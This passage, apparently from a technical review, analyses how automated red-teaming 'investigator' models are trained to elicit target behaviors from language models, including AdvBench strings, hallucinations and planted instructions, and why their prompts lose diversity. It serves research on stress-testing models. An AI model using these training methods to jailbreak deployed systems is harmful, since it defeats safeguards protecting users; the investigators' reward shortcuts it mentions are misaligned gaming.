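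On AdvBench, by contrast, the combined figure for the strings is higher than any mixture of the four listed investigators could reach, in either nats or bits. The figure for the requests is too high in nats but possible in bits. If the entropies are per token, both figures exceed the limit by much more, because combining the rounds then adds very little entropy. Including the fine-tuned investigator as a fifth component would raise the limits in nats only to 2.44 and 1.99, still below the combined figures.

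So the combined AdvBench figures must have been calculated differently, or from different models, than the figures for the individual rounds. The mixture may have consisted of the early DPO versions from the penalty stage, which have higher entropy. Or the calculation may have scored prompts from one round with the probabilities of another. That would give a cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and becomes very large when one investigator writes prompts to which another assigns low probability. Either way, the jump from 0.107 to 3.416 does not measure how much the diversity of the prompts grew.

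### New wordings or new families?

The figures for individual rounds don't have this problem, and on the AdvBench strings they rise from 0.107 to 1.697. But all the prompts that Li and colleagues print from these four rounds still ask the target model to reproduce the string. Some tell it to answer every message with the string, and one asks for a rewrite that changes nothing. The later prompts contain more misspellings and repeated phrases. These features are an easy way to earn the bonus because they make a prompt improbable under the earlier investigators without changing how it works.

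The printed examples can't rule out other families, because they all concern a single string and each is the best of 25 candidates by log-probability. A request to copy would usually win that selection even if half of the candidates did something else. The requests in the examples vary more. Rounds 1 and 2 give the target model a character to play, while rounds 3 and 4 ask for a single short example.

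Three penalized rounds produced natural openings for the red panda passage but, as far as the examples show, only further requests to copy for the AdvBench strings. Ordinary messages may hardly ever lead a chat model to those exact words, in which case there was no other successful family to find. The weakness of a penalty on exact wording could also explain the result, and both could be true. To test this, one could write successful prompts of another kind by hand, check that they score higher than the requests to copy after the penalty, and include them among the DPO candidates. If the next investigator learned to write similar prompts for new strings, that would show that the earlier rounds had missed a family that works.

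## What training on behavior descriptions finds

Li and colleagues use two-stage training to find prompts that elicit one particular response word for word, so they have less freedom than a behavior description would allow.

### A response first, then a prompt

The method uses two models, a response writer and a prompt writer. To train the response writer, Li and colleagues collect the target model's replies to ordinary chat prompts. GPT-4o mini writes a question $R$ about each reply, and the judge answers it with $a$. The response writer learns from these examples to produce a response $y$ that fits a given question and answer. DPO and Frank-Wolfe training then refine it, with the judge's log-probability $\log p_v(a\mid R,y)$ as the reward. Given a description of hoarding, the response writer might produce a monologue about a drawer of old receipts.

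The prompt writer sees the monologue but not the description, and its reward is $\log p_m(y\mid x)$, the reward used for eliciting an exact string. In the final test, the judge scores whatever the target model writes, so the target model doesn't have to reproduce the monologue. During training, however, a prompt that leads to an equally good monologue with different wording receives little reward.

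This arrangement makes entropy hard to interpret. For one description, let $Y$ be the response that the response writer picks and $X$ the prompt that the prompt writer produces for it. Then

$$H(X)=H(Y)+H(X\mid Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

The last term measures how uncertain the response is when the prompt is known. If every prompt contains the monologue it is meant to elicit, this term is zero, and all the variety in the monologues counts as variety in the prompts. With 500 equally likely monologues and a single template, the prompt entropy would be $\ln 500\approx6.2$, even though every prompt belongs to the same family.

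Li and colleagues also tried the direct route, in which one investigator writes prompts from the description and DPO rewards the judge's score. They tested it on descriptions of the same type as the fine-tuning data:

| Source of the prompts | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned investigator | −1.13 |
| One-stage DPO | −1.13 |
| Two-stage DPO | −0.70 |
| Original chat prompts | −0.77 |

Direct training brought no improvement, while the two-stage method raised the typical probability of the wanted answer from 32% to 50%, slightly higher than with the prompts that produced the original replies. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The judge's score may be a poor guide for small steps because it depends only on the target model's greedy response, and a change to the prompt may leave that response unchanged or replace it with one that scores about the same. The log-probability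 of a fixed text shifts with nearly every change to the prompt. These were early experiments, so a better-tuned version of the direct method might have worked. They also don't show what kinds of prompt an investigator would write after successful training on the description alone.

### Results on hallucinations and aberrant behavior

Li and colleagues tested the two-stage method on two sets of descriptions. The hallucination set has 3,600 descriptions, and a response matches one if it supports a particular false answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. For the other set, GPT-4o extracted 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behavior from DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was both the target model and the judge during training. A description counted as a success if at least one of 25 prompts produced a response that passed.

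| Investigator | Hallucination: success | Hallucination: judge score | Aberrant behavior: success | Aberrant behavior: judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 81.7% | −3.047 | 75.5% | −1.226 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 83.7% | −2.685 | 80.6% | −0.802 |
| Round 2 | 84.9% | −2.584 | 80.5% | −0.814 |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | −2.568 | 80.9% | −0.774 |
| All three combined | 85.2% | −2.612 | 80.7% | −0.798 |

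The fine-tuned investigator had learned only to predict plausible responses and prompts, yet it already succeeded on about four in five descriptions, compared with 2.6% of the AdvBench strings. This gap is the best sign in these experiments that many more prompts elicit a described behavior than elicit an exact string. However, the subjects also differ, and developers have less reason to prevent an error about bullfighting than text like the AdvBench strings.

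The judge scores for hallucinations correspond to a typical probability of only 5% to 8%, so most of the success comes from having 25 prompts to try. The averages don't show how much the results depend on these repeated attempts.

Pooling all the prompts from the three hallucination rounds raised success to 93%, but it also increased the number of prompts per description from 25 to 75. More prompts would help even without a new strategy, so the increase may not be a sign that different strategies work for different descriptions, as Li and colleagues suggest. For example, if each prompt succeeded 2% of the time on a hard 27% of the descriptions and always succeeded on the rest, a single investigator would reach 84% with 25 prompts and 94% with 75. With 25 prompts per description, the combined model did only 0.3 percentage points better than the best single round, or about 11 descriptions.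 Testing 75 prompts from the DPO round alone would show how much of the 93% came from variety.

### Three rounds of requests to rewrite

In their February 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues report entropy for the string tasks but not for either set of descriptions. In the abstract for the conference version, they give the same 85% for hallucinations but no measure of diversity. The evidence on prompt families therefore comes from a few printed examples.

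For aberrant behavior, the paper prints one prompt from each round, and all of them are about hoarding. The heading above them describes skin-picking, so the exact description behind these prompts is unclear. The DPO prompt asks the target model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things, though the passage is already a first-person account of keeping a box of useless receipts. The round 2 prompt asks for a similar rewrite of a passage about old newspapers and clothes. The round 3 prompt asks for a more casual version of a passage about sorting through receipts and keeping them.

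The prompts vary a little in subject matter, but each one supplies text that already fits the description, so the target model only has to rephrase it. As with getting the model to copy an exact string, we learn little from this about what the model would do otherwise, in this case when it would talk like a hoarder without being given such text.

The two-stage method makes this outcome likely, because copying earns reward with a fixed monologue just as it does with any other exact string. Requests to rewrite also occur in chat data, so the prompt writer may have reached them more easily than bare requests to repeat.

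The later rounds may have stayed with the same method because the penalty was weak. Li and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 0.1 for descriptions, against 0.5 for web text. At 0.1, a prompt 100 times rarer than a common one must succeed more than 63% as often to overtake it, compared with 10% at 0.5. The description rounds therefore put much less pressure on Frank-Wolfe training to find something new than the web-text rounds did.

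The two printed hallucination prompts, both from the DPO round, work differently. One asks which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target model brings up the red cape by itself. The other is a first-person story by someone who is turning into a vampire, and the target model continues in the same spirit. Neither prompt contains the response it was meant to elicit. (The vampire response also shows how much the judge decides, since it counts a piece of fiction as support for a false claim.)

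So two-stage training doesn't always end in copying. Whether it does may depend on the response being elicited. An ordinary question can easily lead a chat model to write an informative answer about bullfighting, but the model seldom writes a confession about old receipts unless the prompt provides the speaker and most of the content. However, each example concerns a different description, so they don't show whether the investigator would write both a question and a story for the same description.

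### Entropy loss across tasks

Among the tasks with entropy figures, the closest to a behavior description is the set of 50 AdvBench requests, for which Li and colleagues combined a string target, the opening words of an answer, with a judge's rating. DPO reduced entropy much less on this task than on the two pure string tasks:

| | Web text | AdvBench strings | AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
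| Reward | Exact string | Exact string | Opening words and judge |
| Success before DPO | not reported | 2.6% | 42% |
| Entropy before DPO | 0.897 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| Entropy after DPO | 0.400 | 0.107 | 0.299 |
| Relative loss | 55% | 70% | 10% |

Differences between the tasks, as well as the judge, may explain why the prompts stayed varied. The opening words of an answer are shorter than most of the strings, and a wider range of prompts can produce a shorter target. The investigator also had less to change for the requests. The printed prompts from before and after DPO both give the target model a character to play. The fine-tuned investigator had probably picked up this kind of prompt from real chatbot conversations, and it already worked on 42% of the requests, so DPO could improve on it without switching to another kind. For the strings, almost none of the fine-tuned investigator's prompts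 worked, so DPO had to change them much more.

By this reasoning, DPO should have removed little entropy on hallucinations and aberrant behavior, where the fine-tuned investigator started at 82% and 76%. This would be easy to check. The prediction would hold because these tasks start out easy, regardless of whether the target is an exact string or a described behavior.

Which of the two string tasks lost more also depends on whether the loss is absolute or relative. Web text lost more in absolute terms (0.497, versus 0.247 for the AdvBench strings) but less in relative terms. The requests lost the least by either measure, with an absolute loss of 0.034. The experiments also differ in fine-tuning data, number of DPO rounds, and target model, which continues text in one experiment and follows instructions in the others. The penalty weight varied too, from 0.1 for descriptions to 2.0 for the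 requests, but it can't explain these losses because the penalty only begins in round 2.

### Training directly on a judge's verdict

Tava trained an investigator without any target string. In each round, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 behaviors from AdvBench. The target model, Phi-4-mini, answered them, and a classifier decided whether each answer showed the behavior. The only reward was this success flag $r_i$, which was either 1 or 0.

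Training compared each prompt with the other 15 for the same behavior. If $\bar r$ is their average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation, each prompt received the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive weight makes a prompt more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If 4 of the 16 prompts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed, every weight is zero. A success that works in a new way gets exactly as much credit as one that repeats the other three.

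The experiment had three arms, with one run each. In the co-trained arm, the target model also learned to refuse successful prompts and was updated after every second round. The second arm kept the target model fixed, and the third matched the co-trained arm but halved the investigator's learning rate. Retained diversity is again the ratio of embedding distances, which is 1 before training.

| | Co-trained | Fixed target | Half learning rate |
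|---|---|---|---|
| Retained diversity, round 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retained diversity, round 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of the most common opening, rounds 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |
| Success with that opening, rounds 19–24 | 62% | 60% | 33% |
| Success with other openings, rounds 19–24 | 52% | 47% | 23% |

In the co-trained arm, the most common opening (the first four words of a prompt) accounted for 7% to 16% of prompts in rounds 7 to 11 and more than 80% by the end.

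Prompts with other openings still succeeded about half the time in the co-trained and fixed-target arms, so training abandoned prompts that could still elicit the behavior and satisfy the judge. The dominant prompt's advantage of about ten percentage points was enough to cause this. In the formula for the best distribution, at Tava's KL weight of 0.005, a difference of 0.1 in success makes one prompt about 500 million times as likely as another if both were equally likely under the reference model. Training stopped far short of that ratio. Some of the alternatives may have been variants of the dominant prompt, since a new opening doesn't necessarily mean a new family.

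Prompts converged sooner in the fixed-target arm, where the target model didn't learn, than in the co-trained arm. Retained diversity fell below 0.75 by round 10, compared with round 16 in the co-trained arm. The narrowing therefore can't be explained only by the target model learning to refuse everything else. Tava concludes that it probably comes from the reward for success alone, but none of the arms changed this reward, so the evidence is correlational. Tava also didn't measure whether each update made successful prompts more likely.

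In the co-trained arm, the investigator was already effective by round 8, before most of the narrowing occurred, so saving that version would have avoided most of the loss in diversity. In that round, at least one of eight prompts succeeded for 24 of 26 test behaviors, and diversity was about 10% higher than before training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a similar course in three earlier co-trained runs. Diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value in two of them, then fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 times in all three by round 24. Budget influenced the decision to stop there, but the decision also came after measurements had shown narrowing, so the final values are not quite an impartial test.

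The differences in timing between the arms are less certain than the eventual decline. Across the earlier runs, the standard deviation of retained diversity was 0.30 in the first two rounds and 0.03 in the last four. The co-trained and fixed-target arms had identical settings for the first two rounds, yet differed by 0.16 after the second.

Training at half the learning rate seems to have preserved more diversity, but the resulting prompts succeeded less often. At round 24, 53% of its test prompts worked against the original target model, compared with 84% in the co-trained arm. When Tava compared versions with success rates between 50% and 60%, the co-trained arm retained more diversity, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.71 at half the learning rate. Each average covers at most four versions, but the reversal shows how much a comparison of diversity depends on the prompts' success rates.

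### Diversity without a reward for it

Belaire and colleagues seem to report the opposite result. Their investigator also learns from a judge, but they find that it writes more diverse prompts than earlier methods, even though its reward has no diversity term. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's exploration.

The paper's own figures suggest another cause. The full system has two levels: one chooses a guide, such as a persona or style, and the other writes a prompt from it. Diversity was 0.92 when a language model wrote the guides and 0.85 when they came from a fixed set of ten templates. When the prompt-writing level was trained alone, also with reinforcement learning, diversity was only 0.55, lower than for five of the seven earlier methods. If exploration through reinforcement learning were enough to produce high diversity, training the prompt-writing level alone should have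 produced it too.

The guides are an outside source of variety. The prompt-writing level earns extra reward when its prompt resembles the guide, so different guides lead to different prompts. Belaire and colleagues say that guidance helps avoid mode collapse. The conversations may add more variety, since each new prompt follows a different exchange.

This is consistent with Tava's finding, because Tava compared an investigator with its own untrained version, while Belaire and colleagues compared theirs with other methods. An investigator can lose much of its initial diversity and still be more diverse than the other methods. Belaire and colleagues' result suggests that an investigator stays more varied if something else assigns it different approaches.

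### Scoring many responses to one prompt

Tava's untrained investigator succeeded with about 4% of its prompts, which was enough to begin learning. For much rarer behaviors, nearly every prompt would score zero, while the probability of an exact string could still guide training.

The propensity bound, or PRBO, gives behavior descriptions a similar advantage. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed it to find rare behaviors. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much responses meet criteria written in natural language. According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), the responses come from a modified version of the target model that shows the behavior more readily. The reward then accounts for how likely each response is under the original model relative to the modified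 one.

A bound of this kind follows from a standard argument. Let $S(x,y)$ be the judge's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be the modified model. Multiplying each score by $p_m/q$ corrects for the fact that the responses come from $q$ instead of the target model. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_m}[S(x,y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log S(x,y)+\log p_m(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

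Suppose two prompts about tidying a cupboard have never made the target model talk like a hoarder. The modified model does so for both, and the judge gives all its responses full marks. For one prompt, the responses have an average log-probability of −60 under the target model and −52 under the modified model, so the bound is −8. This means the target model would show the behavior at least 0.03% of the time. If the bound for the other prompt is −5, it would do so at least 0.7% of the time. Training can then favor the prompt with the higher bound, even though neither has yet produced the behavior in the target model. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* presents this as a smoother reward for behaviors that are otherwise too rare to learn from.

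If the modified model always writes the same response, $\log q$ is zero, and the bound becomes the exact-string reward plus the judge's score for that string. This can greatly underestimate the rate of the described behavior. For example, if a prompt elicits hoarding 10% of the time through 100,000 different wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, the estimate from a single wording is one in a million. The bound is exact when the modified model writes acceptable responses in the same proportions as the target model would.

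In the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, the prompt has to lead to a response that another model chose beforehand. Under the propensity bound, the modified model responds to the prompt, so a request for a letter to a landlord is judged on letters and a request for a diary on diary entries. This removes one reason for the requests to rewrite. But copying can still score well. If a prompt dictates a passage about old receipts, both models will repeat it, so $\log p_m$ and $\log q$ will both be close to zero and the bound will be close to its maximum. The propensity bound makes rare behaviors easier to learn from, but like the other rewards, it does not favor variety.

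### What a clean comparison must hold fixed

None of these experiments trains the same investigator on a description and on matching strings. The web-text experiment suggests how to construct such a pair. The target model could write several monologues about hoarding in response to ordinary prompts. Each monologue would be an exact-string target with at least one natural prompt, and one description would cover them all.

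Both sets of runs would need the same target model, starting investigator, fine-tuning data, prompt length, number of training rounds and number of queries to the target model. The KL weight and any penalty on earlier prompts would have to match too. But equal KL weights aren't enough, because the two rewards differ in scale. Running each version at several weights would show how diversity changes with success.

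The comparison should also separate what the investigator sees from what earns the reward, which are the same text in the existing string experiments. Four combinations would distinguish the two influences:

| | Reward for the exact string | Reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator sees the string | Copying is easy and pays best | Copying is easy, but other prompts can pay as well |
| Investigator sees only the description | It cannot copy a text it hasn't seen | It can write its own passage and ask for a copy |

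If prompts become less varied in the top row under both rewards but stay varied in the bottom row, the opportunity to copy matters more than the form of the reward. If they become less varied only in the left column, the exact-string reward is the cause. Two-stage training and the propensity bound could be added as columns, since both use the probabilities of particular responses to reward a described behavior. The test would need descriptions and strings that the investigator hadn't trained on, because otherwise the investigator could memorize which string belongs to which description.

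Exact strings will usually take more training than described behaviors, because fewer prompts elicit them at the start. This difference is part of the effect under study, so matching the starting success rates would remove some of that effect. It is better to compare diversity both after equal training and at equal success rates. If strings lead to narrower prompts after equal training but not at equal success, prompts narrow as success rises, whichever target the investigator trained on.

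At the end, each investigator should write the same number of prompts for each target, and the same judge should score all the responses. The judge would accept both the exact strings and other responses that fit the description, so the string-trained investigators would get credit for either. To count families, someone would have to label the successful prompts for each description separately. Each combination needs several runs because Tava's runs differed so much early in training. The compute required should be manageable, since Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs.

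## Novelty rewards and sampling in proportion to reward

Frank-Wolfe training penalizes a prompt according to how likely earlier investigators were to write it, so changing a couple of words can be enough to avoid the penalty. A novelty reward instead compares the text of each new prompt with the prompts that the investigator wrote earlier in training, and gives the new prompt extra reward for being unlike them.

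Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, took the idea from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Once an investigator has found a few prompts that work, they argue, it can earn the full reward by writing the same ones again. An entropy bonus makes the investigator more random, but it can still choose at random among a few old prompts. They therefore use the entropy bonus and add novelty terms:

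$$\text{success}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal H}(x,n),\qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal H}\cos\big(e(x),e(x')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the history, $\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal H}(x,n)$ measures how much the prompt's n-grams overlap with the history, and $e(x)$ is the prompt's embedding. Because of the minus signs, a prompt that resembles the history gets less reward.

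Suppose an investigator has often asked the target model to pretend to be someone who keeps every receipt. This prompt elicits hoarding 90% of the time, and its similarity to the history is 0.8 by cosine and 0.7 by Self-BLEU (averaged, so that both lie between 0 and 1). The investigator now also tries the opening of a letter to a landlord about boxes in the hallway, which works 70% of the time and has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. If success is the only reward, the two prompts have an average reward of 0.8, so training reinforces the receipts prompt and discourages the letter. If each novelty term has a weight of 0.3, the receipts prompt earns $0.9-0.3\times1.5=0.45$ and the letter earns $0.7-0.3\times0.4=0.58$, so training reinforces the letter instead.

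This advantage is temporary. As letters fill the history, their own similarity rises and the bonus shrinks, so the investigator has to keep moving.

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on truncated film reviews. The investigator added a few words to each review, and a small target model, GPT-2, continued the text. A classifier then labeled the continuation as toxic or not. Over three runs, the novelty reward produced about as many successes as ordinary reinforcement learning, with clearly more varied prompts. Rewarding variety in the target model's responses increased prompt variety much less.

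These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Hong and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, both of which they had also rewarded. They also counted every prompt written during training. An investigator that moved from one narrow type of prompt to another could therefore produce a varied set over training, even if the finished model wrote only one type. Anyone who wants that variety may need to save the training prompts as well as the model.

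### Earning the bonus without a new kind of prompt

Two more prompts show what else the bonus can favor. One is a reworded role description that asks the target model to answer as a retired sailor with forty broken umbrellas. The other asks for a soup recipe, which is unrelated to hoarding. The numbers are again invented, and the last four columns give the total reward when each novelty term has the weight shown.

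| Prompt | Success | Summed similarity | Weight 0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts (familiar) | 0.90 | 1.50 | **0.90** | 0.45 | −0.60 | −2.10 |
| Sailor (reworded) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 | **0.67** | 0.18 | −0.52 |
| Letter (new family) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | **0.30** | −0.10 |
| Soup recipe (off the goal) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | **−0.04** |

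At a weight of 0.3, the sailor prompt scores highest, although it works in the same way as the familiar prompt. The new family scores highest only at some intermediate weights, and at a weight of 2, abandoning the goal scores highest. The useful range of weights depends on numbers that change as the history grows, so a fixed weight that works early in training may fail later.

Real investigators find such shortcuts too. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noticed that adding arbitrary text to a prompt was an easy way to raise diversity, so they introduced a length penalty to discourage it. Tan and colleagues' investigator rewrites a given request. To keep it from drifting off the goal, they grant part of the reward only if another model finds that the rewrite has the same meaning and aim.

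*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, which arises when the history is long. If the bonus depends on a prompt's average similarity to everything written so far, each new prompt hardly changes that average. Suppose the history contains 10,000 prompts and an unusual one has an average similarity of 0.300 to them. After the investigator writes it 100 more times, the average is still only 0.307, so the investigator still receives nearly the whole bonus for repeating it. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with only its $k$ nearest neighbors in the history. With $k=10$, the average similarity reaches 1 after ten copies.

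Zhao and colleagues also change how success counts by requiring only that the average classifier score reach a set level. Ordinary training with a small $\beta$ strongly favors a prompt that scores 0.96 over one that scores 0.83, even though the first isn't meaningfully better. In their method, the weight on success rises while the average is below the set level and falls while it is above, which gives the diversity terms more influence. Because the requirement applies to the average, some prompts can fail as long as others make up for them.

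### How much the penalty contributes

Tan and colleagues compare each prompt only with earlier successes, so failed experiments don't use up novelty. For a similarity $s$, the penalty is $e^{ks}-1$ with $k=\ln(11/6)$, which gives 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at 1. (As in the formula for their diversity score, the printed signs appear to be wrong.)

Their ablation separates the penalty from the alternating training, in which the defending and evaluating models learn along with the investigator. Success is on two target models, one of which is much more resistant:

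| Training | Diversity | Success, easier target | Success, harder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Alternation only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Both | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |

The penalty lowered success on the easier target by 3 points without alternation and by 5.5 points with it. It prevented an almost total collapse when the investigator trained alone, but added little to the variety that alternation already produced. When the target model learns to refuse familiar prompts, repeating them stops earning reward, even without a measure of distance. This may not last, since Tava's co-trained investigator kept most of its variety for 12 rounds and then lost nearly half of it by round 24.

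The collapsed investigator almost never succeeded on the harder target. Its one way of prompting had worked on the easier target but apparently didn't transfer. The difference between 6.0% and 6.6%, however, is only six prompts in a thousand.

### Varied goals, then varied attempts

Beutel and colleagues get much of their variety before training starts, by having a language model write a long list of goals, each with an instruction and a criterion. One harmless example is to persuade the user to exercise daily, with the criterion "urges daily exercise". During training, a judge answers whether the response meets that goal's criterion, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward, which they call a rule-based reward. Each criterion is a behavior description in the sense used here.

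The investigator also receives an example prompt for the goal, usually one that doesn't work, and earns reward for staying fairly close to it. Because the examples differ by goal, this keeps the investigator from using the same prompt for every goal.

Its prompts may still share a style. Beutel and colleagues therefore have the investigator make five attempts in a row at each goal, with the earlier attempts in view. From the second attempt on, attempt $x_T$ earns

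$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(e_{\text{style}}(x_t),\,e_{\text{style}}(x_T)\big)$$

To obtain $e_{\text{style}}$, they remove from each new prompt's embedding the directions spanned by the embeddings of the example prompts in the batch. The remainder should reflect how the investigator asks rather than what it asks for. Because the reward uses the maximum, one near-copy among the earlier attempts is enough to lose it.

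They multiply the separate rewards instead of adding them. In the hoarding example, the soup recipe would then not win at any weight, because its success of zero makes the product zero.

Beutel and colleagues tried two tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target model and three runs per method. These are the results for eliciting responses that the target model's developers had trained it to avoid:

| Training | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
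|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with an example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| With reward for new attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| With reward for attempts in a new style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding only success produced the usual collapse. Varying the goals and examples restored much of the variety but lowered the success rate by 7 points, and rewarding new styles lowered it by another 10. The novelty reward did worse on both success and variety, although its success rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 42 points) that the average means little. The paper also describes its prompts as much alike, even though their diversity score was four times that of the collapsed investigator.

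The variety between goals came mostly from the example prompts. Success in this task was the average of the scores from the per-goal judge and a general classifier of unsafe text, and the investigator often scored well on the classifier without meeting the goal. By the per-goal criterion, success was only 15% with goals and examples and 3% with the reward for new attempts. In an ablation, too, staying close to the examples contributed more to diversity than the per-goal reward did.

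In the other task, the investigator had to plant an instruction in a text that the target model read while answering an unrelated question. There was no general classifier, so success was measured only by the criterion for the particular goal. The success rate averaged between 32% and 42%, compared with 2% before training, so the investigator pursued the individual goals. Overall diversity was 0.20 or 0.21, close to the untrained model's 0.23. Rewarding attempts in a new style raised style diversity from 0.56 to 0.62, but this difference is unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was 0.15.

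Both sets of figures seem to compare prompts for different goals at the same attempt number, so they provide little evidence of how much the attempts at a single goal differed. The evidence for that is a few printed examples. In these, the investigator mostly repeated itself without the reward for new attempts, and its text changed from one attempt to the next when the reward was added.

### A diversity reward that helped once and failed once

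Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, test whether an investigator can work towards goals absent from its training. A large language model turns each goal into a judge's rubric, a list of specific instances, and a list of ways to phrase the request. The investigator, an 8-billion-parameter model, receives one instance and one way of phrasing at a time, which means that much of the variety comes from its instructions.

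Training raised the investigator's average success on familiar goals from 34% to 85%, and its success on new goals from 21% to 29%. The trained investigator's successful prompts were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, even with such varied instructions.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for prompts that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one setting, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on new ones, and the successful prompts became more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had given the best results without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the investigator hardly succeeded even on familiar goals. The cause of the collapse is unknown, because the settings differed in target model, judge and length of training, and limited computing power allowed only one run of each.

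One possible cause is the scale of the rewards, since success and diversity had equal weights. For the best setting, the paper gives the reward for a successful prompt as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. At 0.2, the investigator gains as much from lowering its average similarity by 0.2 as from turning a failure into a success. But the setting that improved also used 0.2, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

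Unlike a growing history, a fixed reference set also doesn't penalize repetition. If the investigator finds one successful prompt that is unlike all the references, it can write that prompt every time and still earn the full bonus. Nothing in the reward prevents this, though the improvement in one setting shows that it doesn't always happen. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the prompts, they could not identify any additional features that the diversity reward had produced.

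### Rewarding rare strategies

Song and colleagues reward the investigator for the strategies it uses, in addition to distance between texts. Their investigator writes several messages for the target model to answer in turn. A language model labels the strategies in each message from a fixed list, and training compares the results with those of other attempts at the same goal. If $p_k(x)$ is strategy $k$'s share of the labels in attempt $x$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average share among the successful attempts, the reward is

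$$R_{\text{strategy}}(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log\bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

with $\alpha=0.3$. Suppose one strategy makes up 80% of the labels in the group and another 20%. An attempt that uses only the common strategy earns $-\ln0.8=0.22$, and one that uses only the rare strategy earns $-\ln0.2=1.61$. Rewording an attempt doesn't change its labels, so it earns nothing here.

An attempt earns this reward only if it scores above a threshold for success, so it can't earn it by drifting off the goal. The threshold applies to each attempt, whereas Zhao and colleagues use an average.

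An investigator can still earn part of the reward without changing what makes its prompts work. If an attempt's labels are split evenly between the common strategy and the rare one, the reward is 0.71, more than three times that of the common strategy alone. Song and colleagues intend this, because adding a neglected strategy to a message is less risky than replacing one that works. Combining strategies in this way may also have raised the method's strategy count, which was 1.6 to 2.0 times that of the most effective earlier method at equal numbers of successes.

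Song and colleagues also varied the combined weight of their diversity rewards on 30 goals, with five attempts at each. At least one attempt succeeded for all 30 goals at roughly a third of the usual weight, for 28 at the usual weight, and for 22 at about twice the usual weight. Moderate weights therefore reduced success only slightly when several attempts were allowed, which makes sense because varied attempts are less likely to fail together.

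### Sampling in proportion to reward

All these methods add something to a reward that the investigator then tries to maximize. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different training goal. It should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}R(x')$$

If the receipts prompt and the letter were the only possible prompts, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, $Z$ would be 1.6, and the investigator should write the receipts prompt 56% of the time and the letter 44% of the time. Writing the receipts prompt more often than that would count as an error, even though it has the higher reward.

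Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the usual method learns an estimate, $Z_\theta$, along with the investigator. It minimizes the trajectory-balance loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TB}}(x)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

where the trajectory is the sequence of tokens that makes up the prompt. If the loss is zero for every prompt, the probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

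Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, first applied GFlowNets to this kind of search. Their reward is

$$R(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}\,\exp\!\big(\bar s(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average log-probability that the classifier assigns to the wanted property of the response. This has the same form as the best distribution for ordinary training with an entropy bonus, $q^*$, and Lee and colleagues note that for text the two approaches are equivalent. So a GFlowNet doesn't aim for more variety than a well-regularized investigator, and at a small enough $\beta$ even a perfectly trained one would collapse.

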